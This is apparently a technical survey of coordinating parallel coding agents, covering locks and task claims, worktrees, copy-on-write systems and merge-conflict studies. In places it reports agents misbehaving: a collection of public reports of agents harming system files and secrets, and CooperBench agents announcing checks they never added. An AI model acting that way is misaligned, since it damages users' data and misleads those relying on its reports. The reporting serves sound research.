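When all five agents acted at once without exchanging messages, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%, compared with 13% for agents that chose their moves at random. The Gemini agents had no deadlocks in 20 runs when they were told which fork to take first, with odd-numbered and even-numbered diners starting on opposite sides. Three rounds of discussion before each move also eliminated deadlocks, but a single round barely helped.

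The benchmark records a deadlock as soon as every fork is taken and no agent can eat, even though the agents could still put their forks down. It also counts runs that reach the time limit as deadlocks. The percentages therefore overstate how often the agents would be permanently stuck.

Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *TraceFix* that adding locks to a group of agents "reshapes failures rather than removing them", because deadlocks replace races. In their system, an AI model drafts a plan for which agents lock what and who sends messages to whom. A program called a model checker then tries every possible order of the steps, within set limits. If it finds a deadlock, or an agent that finishes while still holding a lock, it returns the sequence of steps that led there, and the AI model repairs the plan.

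All 48 plans eventually passed, 30 of them on the first attempt. The nine plans that involved only locks needed no repairs, so the difficulty came from combining locks with messages.

The researchers then ran agents on simulated tasks with checked and unchecked plans. The checked plans reduced the share of runs that ended in deadlock or livelock from 31.1% to 14.1%. In a livelock, agents keep acting but make no progress. During these runs, a monitor rejected attempts to use locks or message channels that were not in the plan. It did not enforce the order of the steps, and Xia and colleagues attribute remaining deadlocks to agents that took steps out of order.

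### Sixteen agents and a folder of claims

The compiler experiment that Carlini described in February 2026 used task locks in a large project. Sixteen agents, each running Claude Opus 4.6 in a separate container, had to write from scratch a C compiler that could compile the Linux kernel. No agent was in charge, and each chose its own next task, usually the most obvious remaining problem.

The repository they shared was a bare one, which holds a project's history but no working files. Each session followed the same steps:

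1. The agent copies the shared repository into its own container.
2. It chooses a task and writes a text file named after it in the folder current_tasks/, such as parse_if_statement.txt.
3. It sends this claim to the shared repository with a Git push.
4. If another agent has already claimed the task, it chooses a different one.
5. It does the work, merges in the other agents' changes, pushes the result and removes the claim.
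6. The restarting script begins a new session in a fresh container.

Git settles competing claims in step 3 because it accepts an ordinary push only if it builds on the newest version in the shared repository. If two agents claim the same task at once, the first push changes the repository, so Git rejects the second. The second agent must then fetch the new version, where it finds a claim file with the same name as its own but different contents. In UT Austin's simplified version of the procedure, the contents differ because each file contains its agent's name. If the files were identical, Git would merge them without reporting a conflict, and both agents would keep the task.

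An unrelated push can also cause a rejection, in which case the agent merges the new changes and tries again. The agents lock tasks but not the repository, which uses optimistic concurrency control. Git rejects a push if the repository has changed since the agent last read it.

The agents worked for two weeks, in nearly 2,000 sessions that cost just under $20,000. They produced a compiler of about 100,000 lines that can build Linux for three kinds of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. But its compiled programs run more slowly than those from GCC, the standard free compiler, even with all optimisations turned off in GCC. It also needs GCC for one part of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini added automatic tests to stop agents from committing such changes.

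Carlini says that merge conflicts were frequent and that the agents could resolve them, but gives no count. The agents claimed tasks rather than files, so their claims could not have prevented these conflicts. An agent working on "if" statements and another working on function definitions might both need to change the same part of the compiler.

The claims also failed to divide the work once the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. Until then, each agent could pick a different failing test, and later a different open-source program to compile. The kernel was a single huge task, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, and 16 agents achieved no more than one would have.

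Carlini does not explain why the claims didn't prevent this. The agents may have chosen their own task names, and Git can't detect that two differently named claims refer to the same bug. Even a perfect lock would not have helped much, because it would have left one agent working on the bug and the other 15 with nothing to do.

Carlini solved the problem by changing the test to compile most of the kernel's files with GCC, which was known to work, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel ran, the selected files were not causing the failure. If it didn't, the agent could switch some of those files back to GCC to narrow down the cause. Agents with different selections found different bugs and could fix them at the same time. Some failures appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together, so Carlini also needed a method for finding such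 pairs.

### Twenty agents and one shared list

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had much less success with locks. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a January 2026 project that used large groups of agents to build a web browser. The first design gave all agents equal status and a shared file listing what each was doing. An agent had to lock the file, check what the others were working on, claim a task, update its status and release the lock.

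Agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it. Some failed while holding it, and some tried to take a lock they already had. Others changed the file without taking the lock, which an advisory lock cannot prevent. Even when the locking worked, 20 agents got through only as much work as two or three. *Towards self-driving codebases*, a later and more detailed account by Lin, puts the figure at one to three and adds that more prompting did not help.

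A short calculation shows what a slowdown of this size implies. Let C be the time one agent needs for a full cycle of claiming and doing a task when nobody is in its way, and let H be the part of that time during which it holds the lock. One agent working alone completes 1/C cycles per minute. Since only one agent can hold the lock at a time, the whole group can complete at most 1/H. The group can therefore do the work of at most

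(1/H) ÷ (1/C) = C/H

unhindered agents, however many there are. If each agent holds the lock for half its cycle, C/H is 2, and if it holds the lock for a third, C/H is 3. The throughput of two or three that Lin first reported is what one would expect if each agent held the lock for between a third and a half of its cycle.

For example, suppose a cycle takes ten minutes and the agent holds the lock for four of them. The lock can then keep at most 2.5 agents busy. If 20 agents take turns, each gets the lock once every 80 minutes, so it works for ten minutes and waits for 70. This agrees with Lin's remark that the agents spent most of their time waiting. To keep all 20 busy, each could hold the lock for at most 30 seconds per cycle.

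The calculation assumes that the lock caused the whole slowdown, and Lin doesn't report how long agents held it. But an agent could plausibly hold the lock for a third of a cycle if it takes the lock in one tool call, thinks about which task to choose, and releases the lock in a later call. Locks that agents forget to release would raise the average further.

Cursor next tried optimistic writes. Any agent could read the file at any time, but a write failed if the file had changed since the agent last read it. Lin found this simpler and more robust, and it reduced the waiting. But the agents still made little progress, because they avoided difficult tasks in favour of small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the whole project.

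The third design gave agents different roles. Planners studied the code and created tasks, and workers completed them without coordinating with each other. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue. When Fortune (2026) covered the project that January, Cursor was running hundreds of agents in these roles. They worked for nearly a week and wrote more than a million lines of code.

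Cursor later gave each worker a private copy of the repository, removed the judge, and let planners appoint other planners for parts of the project. It also removed an integrating agent that had checked and merged all the work, because hundreds of workers were waiting for its approval.

Some locks remained inside the tools the agents used. Git and Cargo, the standard build tool for Rust, lock shared files while they work. A programmer working alone hardly notices these locks, but they make hundreds of agents on one machine interfere with each other.

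### Why the results differed

The two projects used locks in very different ways:

| | Anthropic's compiler | Cursor's first design |
|---|---|---|
| What an agent locked | One task | The list of everyone's tasks |
| How long it kept the lock | The whole task | About a third to a half of its cycle, by the calculation above |
| Who had to wait | Nobody, while other tasks were available | Every agent that wanted to read or update the list |
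| Who enforced the lock | Git, when two claims had the same name | The agents themselves |

The compiler agents held their locks for much longer than a few minutes. If all 16 ran continuously for two weeks, their 2,000 sessions averaged about 2.7 hours each. The long locks did little harm because a claim on one task left all the others free. The agents shared the repository, but each needed it only while pushing. If they ran continuously, a session ended about every ten minutes across the group, so two agents seldom had to claim a task at the same time.

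Lyu and colleagues point out that two-phase locking, a standard database method, would make an agent that locks several files hold those locks until its task is over, blocking every other agent that needs the same data.

The consequences of a failed lock also differed. Kleppmann distinguishes locks that save effort from locks that protect data. The compiler agents' claims mostly served to save effort. If two agents did the same task, Anthropic wasted the price of a session, about $10 on average, and Git still required the second agent to merge its work with the first's. Cursor's lock protected data, since an agent that wrote to the list without it could erase another agent's claim.

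In the compiler project, Git would not have stopped an agent from starting a task without claiming it, so the claims were advisory too. But an agent that claimed a task could not make the locking mistakes Lin describes, because it never had to lock or unlock the repository.

The two projects used different models, prompts and tasks, and neither team ran the same job with and without locks, so the results can't isolate the effect of locking. The projects also suggest opposite conclusions about leadership. Lin blames the lack of a hierarchy for the agents' timid choices, while Carlini's agents had no leader and still produced a working compiler. Carlini's tests may explain part of this difference. He put most of his effort into tests that showed agents what was still broken, which gave them a supply of well-defined problems without a planner. When that supply ran out at the kernel stage, the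 agents stalled until Carlini stepped in.

### Task claims in later systems

Claude Code's agent teams, which are experimental and off by default, share a task list with automatic locking. According to Anthropic's guide, the lead session creates the tasks and either assigns them or lets teammates claim the next free one. Each task is pending, in progress or completed. When a teammate claims a task, Claude Code locks a file so that no other teammate can take the same task. Claude Code manages this lock itself, so releasing it doesn't depend on a model, and presumably holds it only while updating the list.

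If a teammate finishes a task but fails to mark it as completed, the task blocks those that depend on it, much like a stale lock. The guide describes no expiry time for claims. However, Claude Code automatically notifies the lead when a teammate finishes or stops because of a service error, which gives the lead a chance to notice unfinished work.

Cursor has since rebuilt its system. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* compares the old and new versions on the task of recreating SQLite, a widely used database program, from its manual. With the model Grok 4.5 in every role, the old version produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts in under two hours, before Cursor paused it. The new version produced fewer than 1,000 in four hours. In the old run, 1,173 agents worked on the most contested file, which had 7,771 of the conflicts.

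These figures show that dividing agents into planners and workers did not solve the problem by itself. In January, Lin reported that hundreds of workers could push to the same branch with few conflicts, but the old version did much worse on this task. Cursor changed many things at once in the new version, including its own replacement for Git, shared records of design decisions and a neutral agent that resolves merge conflicts. The comparison can't show how much each change helped.

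The new version also brought back a limited file lock. Workers can flag a file that has grown too large, and the system then blocks new commits to it while another agent splits it into smaller files. This lock does not depend on the workers' cooperation.

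## Does a private copy of the code prevent interference?

Agents that share a folder have to avoid each other's files or take turns using them. If each agent has a private copy of the project, they can all edit any file at the same time, and someone merges their changes later. This keeps agents from overwriting or testing each other's half-finished code. But it does not separate anything outside the copy, and it delays conflicts between finished changes until the merge.

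### One edit in three kinds of copy

Suppose the login agent has to change a timeout in settings.py from 30 minutes to 60 while the search agent works on the same project.

A full clone is a second repository with its own working files and its own .git folder, where Git keeps every saved version.

1. The developer clones the project into a separate folder for each agent.
2. The login agent edits settings.py in its folder. The search agent's settings.py still says 30.
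3. The login agent commits the change, and Git saves it in that clone's history store.
4. The search agent can't see the commit until someone transfers it with a push or a fetch.

Carlini's compiler agents worked this way. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes clones as impractical for large projects because of the disk space and set-up time they need, though clones on the same disk can share some history files.

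A worktree has its own working files but uses the original repository's history store.

1. The command `git worktree add` creates a folder for each agent and fills it with the files Git records. In place of a history store, the folder has a small file that points to the original repository.
2. The login agent edits its own settings.py, and the search agent's copy stays the same.
3. The login agent commits the change, and Git saves it in the shared history store.
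4. The search agent's files still don't change, but it can read or merge the commit at once, without a push or a fetch.

A copy-on-write file system copies nothing at the start. BranchFS, an experimental system that Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, describe, works like this:

1. BranchFS creates a branch for each agent, which is at first just an empty folder for that agent's changes. These branches are separate from Git's.
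2. The login agent reads settings.py. Its branch has no version of the file, so BranchFS returns the original.
3. When the agent first changes the file, BranchFS copies the whole file into the agent's branch and makes the edit there.
4. The login agent now gets the edited version, while the search agent still gets the original.
5. If the login agent's branch commits, BranchFS copies the changed file back to the original project.

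New clones and worktrees lack the developer's uncommitted changes and any files Git is set to ignore, such as installed libraries or a local file of passwords. An agent may have to reinstall the libraries before it can run a test. A copy-on-write branch starts with everything in the folder, which avoids the reinstallation but also gives the agent the passwords.

None of the three prevents stale reads. In the earlier example of the renamed function, the feature agent's copy would still contain f_A, so its code would pass its tests there and fail only after the merge.

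### What worktrees still share

Each worktree has its own files, current branch and list of changes ready to commit. Worktrees of the same repository share nearly everything else that Git stores:

- **History store.** If an agent deletes or damages the original .git folder, every worktree loses its history.
- **Branch names.** A branch created in one worktree exists in all of them. Git normally won't open the same branch in two worktrees, but an agent can delete a branch that nobody has open, even if it is waiting for someone to merge it.
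- **Stash.** Git's stash holds unfinished changes that someone has set aside. An agent that restores the latest entry may get another agent's work.
- **Hooks.** A script that one agent adds to the shared hooks can run when another agent, or the developer, next commits.
- **Repository configuration.** If an agent changes the address to which Git sends commits, it changes for every worktree, unless the developer has set up separate configurations.

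Git keeps one stash for the whole repository, although an unsigned wiki page, *Multi-Session Agent Coordination*, claims that each worktree has its own.

A worktree is also not a security boundary, because it is an ordinary folder. An agent in one worktree can open a file in another by using its path, since both agents normally run under the same user account. Worktrees isolate agents' files only if the agents stay in their own folders, although Ishibashi and colleagues say worktrees provide "complete filesystem isolation".

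Many harmful actions also take place outside the project. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of agents misusing files, including 207 that described actual harm or a working attack. Of the reports that identified the files involved, 42% concerned system files, the user's other files or secrets such as passwords. A worktree does not block access to any of these. The figure is based on public reports, so it doesn't measure how often agents cause such harm.

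### The CAID experiment

The most direct test of private copies is Geng and Neubig's experiment of March 2026 with CAID, the system in which a manager agent assigns work to engineer agents. Each run follows these steps:

1. The manager studies the project and builds a dependency graph, which shows which pieces of work need which others. A piece is ready once everything it depends on is in the main branch.
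2. The manager assigns ready pieces to the engineers.
3. Each engineer works in its own worktree, created from the main branch.
4. The engineer runs the tests that use the files it changed and fixes any failures before committing.
5. The manager merges the commit into the main branch. If Git reports a conflict, the engineer brings the latest main branch into its worktree, resolves the conflict and submits the work again.
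6. The manager updates the graph and assigns the next piece.

The rule about testing was only an instruction, so untested code could still reach the main branch. If an engineer on a programming task stopped without committing, the prompt told the manager to inspect the engineer's worktree and merge whatever was finished.

Geng and Neubig used two benchmarks, Commit0-Lite and PaperBench. Commit0-Lite has 16 Python libraries with their function bodies removed, and the score is the share of each library's tests that pass. PaperBench asks agents to reproduce 20 research papers. They used a cheaper version of PaperBench, in which another model grades the code without running the experiments.

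With Claude Sonnet 4.5, they also tested a shared workspace, in which all the engineers used one folder and the manager told them to keep to separate files. Both the worktree and shared-workspace runs used four engineers on Commit0-Lite and two on PaperBench.

| Arrangement | Commit0-Lite | PaperBench |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 53.1% | 57.2% |
| Shared workspace with instructed separation | 56.1% | 55.5% |
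| Separate worktrees | 59.1% | 63.3% |

On Commit0-Lite, half of the six-point gain came from having a manager divide the work, and the other half came from worktrees. On PaperBench, the engineers in a shared folder did worse than one agent working alone. Geng and Neubig suggest this is because a paper, unlike a library with empty functions, does not come already divided into files. The engineers in shared folders also took more steps than those in worktrees, which fits the idea that they spent effort dealing with interference.

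#### How strong is the result?

The researchers tested whether CAID's gains over the single agent could be due to chance. A p-value is the probability of a gain at least as large as the one observed if the two arrangements were equally good on average, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. For Sonnet 4.5, CAID's gains had p-values of 0.006 on Commit0-Lite and 0.046 on PaperBench. The researchers report no such test comparing worktrees with the shared workspace.

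These one-sided tests checked only whether CAID was better. A two-sided test, which also checks whether it was worse, doubles the p-values to about 0.01 and 0.09. The PaperBench gain is not significant by that stricter standard. CAID scored lower than the single agent on seven of the 20 papers.

Results can also vary a lot from one run to the next. The two CAID runs on the machine-learning library minitorch, described earlier, scored 8.7% and 34.3%. That difference would move the average over 16 libraries by 1.6 points, more than half of the three-point advantage of worktrees over the shared workspace. The main results give minitorch 34.4%, close to the better run. If the weaker run's score replaced it, CAID's average would be 57.5%, and the two-sided p-value for its gain over the single agent would rise to about 0.06.

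CAID agents also took more steps, averaging 313 per library on Commit0-Lite, while the single agent averaged 85 and had a limit of 100. Doubling that limit barely changed the single agent's scores, which Geng and Neubig take as evidence that more steps alone would not have helped. But with Sonnet 4.5 on PaperBench, only two of the 20 single-agent runs had reached the original limit, so raising it would have made no difference to most of them. A better comparison would be to run the single agent several times for the same money as CAID and keep the best attempt.

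The paper's abstract reports larger gains, of 25.6 points on PaperBench and 14.7 on Commit0. These come from MiniMax 2.5, a weaker model that averaged 10.5% on PaperBench when working alone and scored zero on 13 of the 20 papers. Sonnet 4.5 gained about six points on each benchmark. A third model, GLM 4.7, gained 7.4 points on PaperBench and 3.6 on Commit0-Lite. The 3.6-point gain was not significant, even in the one-sided test.

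#### More agents, more time

CAID was slower than a single agent. With Sonnet 4.5 on Commit0-Lite, it took 2.3 times as long and cost 4.3 times as much. On PaperBench, it took 15% longer and cost twice as much. CAID's engineers worked in parallel, but its manager merged their work one piece at a time.

Adding engineers eventually made the results worse. On simpy, a simulation library, CAID passed 92.1% of the tests with four engineers and 44.3% with eight. In the larger team, the manager gave several engineers different functions in the same file. Their worktrees kept them from overwriting each other while they worked, but left competing versions of the file to merge.

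Private copies save more time when nobody has to combine them. Ishibashi and colleagues built Vesper, which searches for better algorithms by having agents write competing programs. They tested it on fitting 26 circles into a square to make the sum of their radii as large as possible. Each agent improved an earlier program in its own worktree, and Vesper scored the results separately.

Four agents in worktrees finished 3.2 to 3.9 times as fast as one agent would have. In the longest case, the time fell from about 70 hours to 20. The researchers estimated the time for one agent by adding up the running times of the parallel agents, which exaggerates the speedup if the agents slowed each other down. They did not run Vesper's agents in a shared folder, so the result shows the benefit of parallel work but not how much of that benefit required worktrees.

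### Copies that cover more than Git

A Git commit can save only files inside the repository, and it normally leaves out ignored files. It can't undo the installation of a program elsewhere on the machine or restore a running server to an earlier state. Three experimental systems cover more: BranchFS, the file system YoloFS by Zhong and colleagues, and a container system that Guo, Zhang and colleagues developed at NVIDIA (*TimeTravelContainer*, 2026).

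| System | What it keeps private | How a result takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| BranchFS | All file changes in a chosen folder, including build output and installed packages | The first branch to commit wins, and the others become invalid |
| YoloFS | The agent's file changes anywhere on the machine | The user reviews the changes and commits them |
| TimeTravelContainer | Files, running programs, memory and connections inside the container | Work continues in the chosen branch |

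#### BranchFS: the first success wins

Wang and Zheng designed BranchFS for agents that try different solutions to the same problem. Suppose three agents try to fix the same bug, each in its own branch. The original folder is read-only while they work, so the files they started from can't change. When one agent's tests pass, its branch commits. BranchFS first applies that agent's deletions to the original folder, then copies in the changed files and invalidates the other two branches.

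This avoids merging because only one branch survives. It would not suit the login and search agents, since only the first to finish would keep its work. Wang and Zheng list merging several branches as future work.

BranchFS alone doesn't keep agents out of each other's branches, which appear as folders in the same place. The developer has to give each agent a separate mount namespace that contains only its own branch. The paper also proposes a new Linux system call, `branch()`, that would stop a losing branch's processes and prevent branches from interfering with each other's processes, but Wang and Zheng have not built it.

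The file system's speed was measured without any agents running on it. Creating a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the folder held 100 files or 10,000. Committing took 0.3 milliseconds for one kilobyte of changes and 2.1 milliseconds for one megabyte. These times are negligible for an agent that spends seconds on each step.

Results for reading and writing are less consistent. Wang and Zheng found that BranchFS wrote slightly faster than the ordinary file system, partly because it doesn't wait for the disk to confirm each write before the branch commits. Zhong and colleagues found that BranchFS wrote about 85% more slowly. Their use of 4-kilobyte blocks instead of 64-kilobyte ones may explain much of the difference, because smaller blocks mean more requests, and each request passes through a separate program. A build that writes many small blocks could therefore slow down noticeably.

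#### YoloFS: nothing is final until the user agrees

YoloFS covers the whole file system, so it catches changes to .bashrc as well as changes in the project. It stores the agent's changes separately and shows the agent the files with those changes applied. The real files stay the same until the user commits the changes. YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and lists the files that changed, so the agent can return to an earlier state if a command did something unexpected. A snapshot can't undo the theft of a password, so YoloFS can also ask the user before letting the agent read a sensitive file.

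Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code prevented the damage in only one task. With YoloFS, it noticed the problem and undid the changes in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, but the original files remained intact and the user could still reject the changes.

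The experiment did not test whether users reviewing the changes would spot those three. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so unexpected changes were easy to see. On 112 ordinary file tasks, Claude Code succeeded about as often with YoloFS as without it (99% and 98%) and needed the user's attention 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9.

These tests used one agent at a time, so they measured protection against a single agent's mistakes. They do not show how well YoloFS would handle two agents with different uncommitted versions of the same file.

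#### TimeTravelContainer: copying running programs

TimeTravelContainer copies a whole container while its programs are running. It extends gVisor, which handles most of a container's system calls itself. Because gVisor tracks the container's processes, files and network connections, TimeTravelContainer can copy them together. The copies share memory until one writes to it, and then the system duplicates only the affected 4-kilobyte piece.

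A coding agent's private copy can therefore include a test database running in the container. If the agent deletes half the records, the database in another branch still has them. Each branch also has its own network ports.

Guo and colleagues tested the system on chip-design programs, which can take minutes to load and use many gigabytes of memory. Copying a prepared session took 1.03 seconds, compared with 86.5 seconds for saving it to disk and reloading it. Sharing reduced memory use by 24% to 72%, depending on the design, the number of copies and how much the copies had changed. Ten rounds of another chip-design task ran 1.7 to 9.7 times faster overall.

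The researchers replayed fixed sequences of commands without a language model, so these times exclude the time a model would spend reasoning. An agent working on a small web application would probably gain less, because its programs start quickly. The paper also doesn't describe a way to merge two branches. An agent can continue from the better one, but combining work from both would need another tool, such as Git.

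### What stays outside the copy

With ordinary clones and worktrees, agents on one machine still share its ports, package caches and temporary folder. They may also share a test database. Many projects name that database in a configuration file that Git tracks, so every worktree gets the same name. If two agents run their tests at once, one may empty a table that the other is still using. The failure looks like a bug, and an agent may waste time trying to fix correct code.

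Developers can avoid this interference by giving each agent its own database name, port numbers and cache folder, as Kolibri's guide does with ports and data folders. Separate containers would also isolate most local resources, but not a database on another machine.

Agents that run under one user account also share the settings in the user's home folder. *Multi-Session Agent Coordination* lists several problems that Claude Code users have reported with parallel sessions:

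| Issue number | Reported problem |
|---|---|
| 29217 | Simultaneous writes corrupt .claude.json, a settings file |
| 25609 | Sessions that start together interfere with each other's login |
| 14124 | Many sessions compete for access to a database |

The wiki has one line on each issue and no information on whether Anthropic has fixed it, so it is unclear whether current versions of Claude Code still have these faults. The page is also wrong about Git's stash, which makes its list weak evidence.

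The reported corruption is plausible. If two sessions each write the whole settings file back, one can overwrite the other's change, which is called a lost update. A session that reads the file while another is writing it may also get an incomplete version that it can't interpret. A program can prevent incomplete reads by writing a complete new file and then renaming it over the old one, which the operating system does in a single step. To prevent lost updates, it still needs a lock or a check that the file hasn't changed.

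Separate worktrees would not help here, because every session would still use the same settings file. Giving each agent its own home folder would separate their settings, but the developer might then have to log in and set up tools for each one.

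## What goes wrong when the copies are merged?

When someone merges two agents' private copies, Git can detect that both agents changed the same piece of text, but not that a change in one file contradicts a change in another.

### How a three-way merge works

Git merges two branches by comparing three versions of each file: the latest version on each branch and the last version they shared, called the common ancestor. Suppose the login agent and the search agent both started from the same settings.py, in which these three settings are several lines apart.

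| Setting | Common ancestor | Login agent's branch | Search agent's branch | Merged file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout in minutes | 30 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Results per page | 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Log level | info | debug | warning | Conflict |

Git takes the login agent's timeout because only that branch differs from the ancestor. If Git compared only the two branches, it would find 60 in one and 30 in the other and couldn't tell which value was the change. Both agents changed the log level, but to different values, so Git writes both versions into the file between marker lines and leaves the merge unfinished until someone edits the file. If both agents had chosen "debug", Git would have accepted the change without a conflict.

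The log level example is a content conflict. Git also reports a modify/delete conflict when one branch changes a file that the other has deleted, and an add/add conflict when both branches create a file with the same name but different contents.

These checks depend on where the changes are rather than what they mean. Two agents cause a conflict if they each add a harmless line at the same place in a file, but usually not if they edit different files, even if one agent's change breaks the other's.

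### A clean merge that breaks the program

A semantic conflict is a pair of changes that merge without a textual clash but don't work together. Suppose a function called session_timeout() returns 1800, the number of seconds before a website logs out an idle user.

1. The login agent changes the function to return milliseconds, so it now returns 1,800,000. The agent finds every existing call to the function and adjusts it.
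2. Meanwhile, the search agent adds a warning to the search page in its own worktree. The warning appears when the user has been idle for more than session_timeout() − 60 seconds. In this copy the function still returns 1800, so the warning comes after 29 minutes, as intended.
3. Someone merges both branches. The changes are in different files, so Git reports no conflict.
4. The search page now waits 1,799,940 seconds before it shows the warning, which is almost 21 days. The website still logs users out after 30 minutes, without any warning.

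As with the renamed function earlier, the login agent could not adjust the new call, which existed only in the other worktree.

The broken interface in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, mentioned earlier, was a conflict of this kind. One agent replaced an invoice field in dollars with a field in whole cents, while another wrote code that added up invoices. The files merged cleanly.

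Some of these conflicts are easier to find than others. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) places build conflicts between textual and semantic conflicts. In a build conflict, the merged program fails to compile, for example because one agent gave a function an extra required input and another agent added a call without it. The timeout example would compile, since both versions of the function return a whole number.

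### How often do agents' pull requests conflict?

A pull request is a proposal to merge a branch into a project's main branch. *AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, April 2026) measured how often pull requests from coding agents conflict with the main branch. It covers the 142,652 pull requests that were still open or had been closed without merging, out of a public collection of 932,791 by five agents.

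For each request, their program copied the repository, restored the main branch and ran an ordinary Git merge. For open requests it used the current main branch, and for closed ones the version from when the request was closed. The program could replay 107,026 requests, and 29,609 of them (27.7%) conflicted. It couldn't replay the rest because their commits or repositories were missing.

| Agent | Pull requests replayed | Share with a conflict |
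|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 16,954 | 15.2% |
| Cursor | 7,196 | 19.7% |
| Devin | 8,241 | 22.8% |
| Claude Code | 779 | 25.9% |
| OpenAI Codex | 73,856 | 31.8% |

These differences don't show that Copilot writes code that is easier to merge, because Ogenrwot and Businge did not adjust the rates for the projects the agents worked on or the size of their changes. Nearly 30% of the requests that typically changed 25 lines conflicted, compared with 9.9% of the smallest requests, which typically changed two. Codex also supplied 69% of the requests, so the overall rate mostly reflects Codex.

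Ogenrwot and Businge left out merged pull requests because Git does not preserve conflicts that someone resolved before the merge. This probably raises the measured conflict rate, because a conflict is one reason a pull request stays unmerged. The main branch also contains changes by people, so the study measures how far an agent's branch has drifted from the project rather than how often two agents' changes conflict.

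Xu and colleagues looked for clashes between agents in a smaller part of the same collection, 33,596 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. Of these, 79% were open at the same time as another agent-written request in the same repository. Ten very active repositories accounted for 91% of the overlapping pairs, so they took only one pair from each repository. In 625 of the 747 pairs they chose, the same product had written both requests, and in the other 122, two products had written one each. They merged the two branches of each pair from their common ancestor.

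| Pair | Pairs they could merge | With a conflict | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same product | 601 | 119 | 19.8% | 16.8% to 23.2% |
| Different products | 115 | 48 | 41.7% | 33.1% to 50.9% |

The gap is too large to be chance, but the cause is unclear. The two groups come from different repositories. A developer who gives one task to two products to compare them would also create this kind of conflict. Xu and colleagues did not check whether the two requests in a pair had the same purpose.

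The method may also count conflicts that neither agent caused. If one agent started its branch later than the other, its branch includes everything that people and other agents added to the main branch in between. The earlier branch may conflict with those additions.

Of the conflicts, 57.6% were content conflicts, 26.8% were modify/delete conflicts and 15.1% were add/add conflicts. So in more than two fifths of cases, the agents had disagreed about whether a file should exist or had each written their own version of a new one. Source code accounted for 84.4% of the conflicted files, while dependency manifests and lock files accounted for only 3.9%. But a few very large conflicts dominate the count by file, so it understates how often manifests and lock files cause trouble. Counted by pair, 19.2% of the conflicts involved at least one of these files.

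#### Why the two rates can't be compared

The first study checked each request against everything that had entered the main branch since the agent began, while the second checked each request against only one other branch. The figures of 27.7% and 19.8% therefore don't show that agents clash with the main branch more often than with each other.

A low rate per pair can mean a high rate per request. Let p be the probability that two open requests conflict, and let k be the number of other requests open at the same time. If the conflicts are independent, the probability that a request conflicts with at least one of the others is

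1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 19.8% and five other open requests, the formula gives 67%. The true figure would probably be lower because real conflicts are not independent. A request that changes a central file is likely to conflict with several others at once. The formula still shows why the two rates measure different things.

The studies also cover different pull requests. Ogenrwot and Businge excluded merged ones and let busy repositories count for more. Xu and colleagues included merged ones and did not give busy repositories more weight. They also mistakenly describe the earlier study as covering every agent's pull request. Neither study has a comparable figure for people. Ogenrwot and Businge cite earlier research on 2,731 Java projects in which nearly 20% of merges needed manual work, but that is a rate per merge, not per pull request.

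Both studies counted only textual conflicts. Neither ran the merged programs, so the frequency of semantic conflicts in real projects remains unknown.

### One feature for each agent

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether the merged code works. The researchers wrote 34 pools of features for 12 open-source libraries. All the features in a pool start from the same version of the library, and the researchers confirmed that one program can contain them all. Each pair of features from the same pool became one of 652 tasks. In 77.3% of the tasks, the researchers' own solutions to the two features conflicted.

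Two agents were each assigned one feature to build and worked in separate containers. They could message each other at any time but couldn't see each other's files. The researchers then merged the two results and ran the tests for both features. A small language model resolved trivial conflicts, such as differences in indentation, so that these would not count as failures. For comparison, a single agent built both features.

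Khatua and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, MiniMax-M2 and two versions of Qwen3. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent doing the work of both. All the models did worse in pairs, though one of the Qwen models did badly alone too. On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30% with four.

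Removing the message tool did not significantly change the agents' success rate. When they had the tool, the agents spent up to 20% of their steps on communication, which significantly reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models. Khatua and colleagues explain that the agents mostly agreed on where to edit, which avoids textual conflicts, rather than on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided the lines of a file between them but still failed because they had never discussed which values their functions should use.

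Early planning was associated with fewer conflicts. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4% of runs ended in a conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise.

To find the causes of failure, the researchers read the records of 50 failed runs:

- In 42%, an agent knew what the other was doing but worked as if it didn't. For example, one agent heard exactly where its partner would insert some code and then wrote its own part as if that code would not exist.
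- In 32%, an agent did not keep a promise. One agent announced that it had added a check, which was missing from the merged code.
- In 26%, communication broke down, for instance because an agent never answered a direct question.

An agent could not verify its partner's claims because it could not see the partner's branch. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents send each other details they can check, such as the exact first line of a function.

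### Do newer models do better?

The models in that experiment date from 2025. In May 2026, the benchmark's developers repeated it with GPT-5.5. CooperBench (2026) reports that pairs of agents with a shared Git repository succeeded in 51% of tasks and a single agent in 56%. This gap could be due to chance. The improvement over the first experiment may come partly from the shared repository, which let agents see each other's code.

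In a third arrangement, a lead agent built its own feature, added its partner's and reran the tests. The agents also shared a task list and notes. This arrangement succeeded in 61% of tasks. In a smaller trial of about 50 tasks, removing the notes halved the number of successes, and removing the task list cut it by a third.

However, merging took time. The lead typically worked for another two minutes and 12 seconds after its partner finished. Two agents produced better results than one but took longer, with a median of four minutes and 23 seconds per task, compared with three minutes and 50 seconds for a single agent. When the team failed, the merged code was usually too broken for any test to start.

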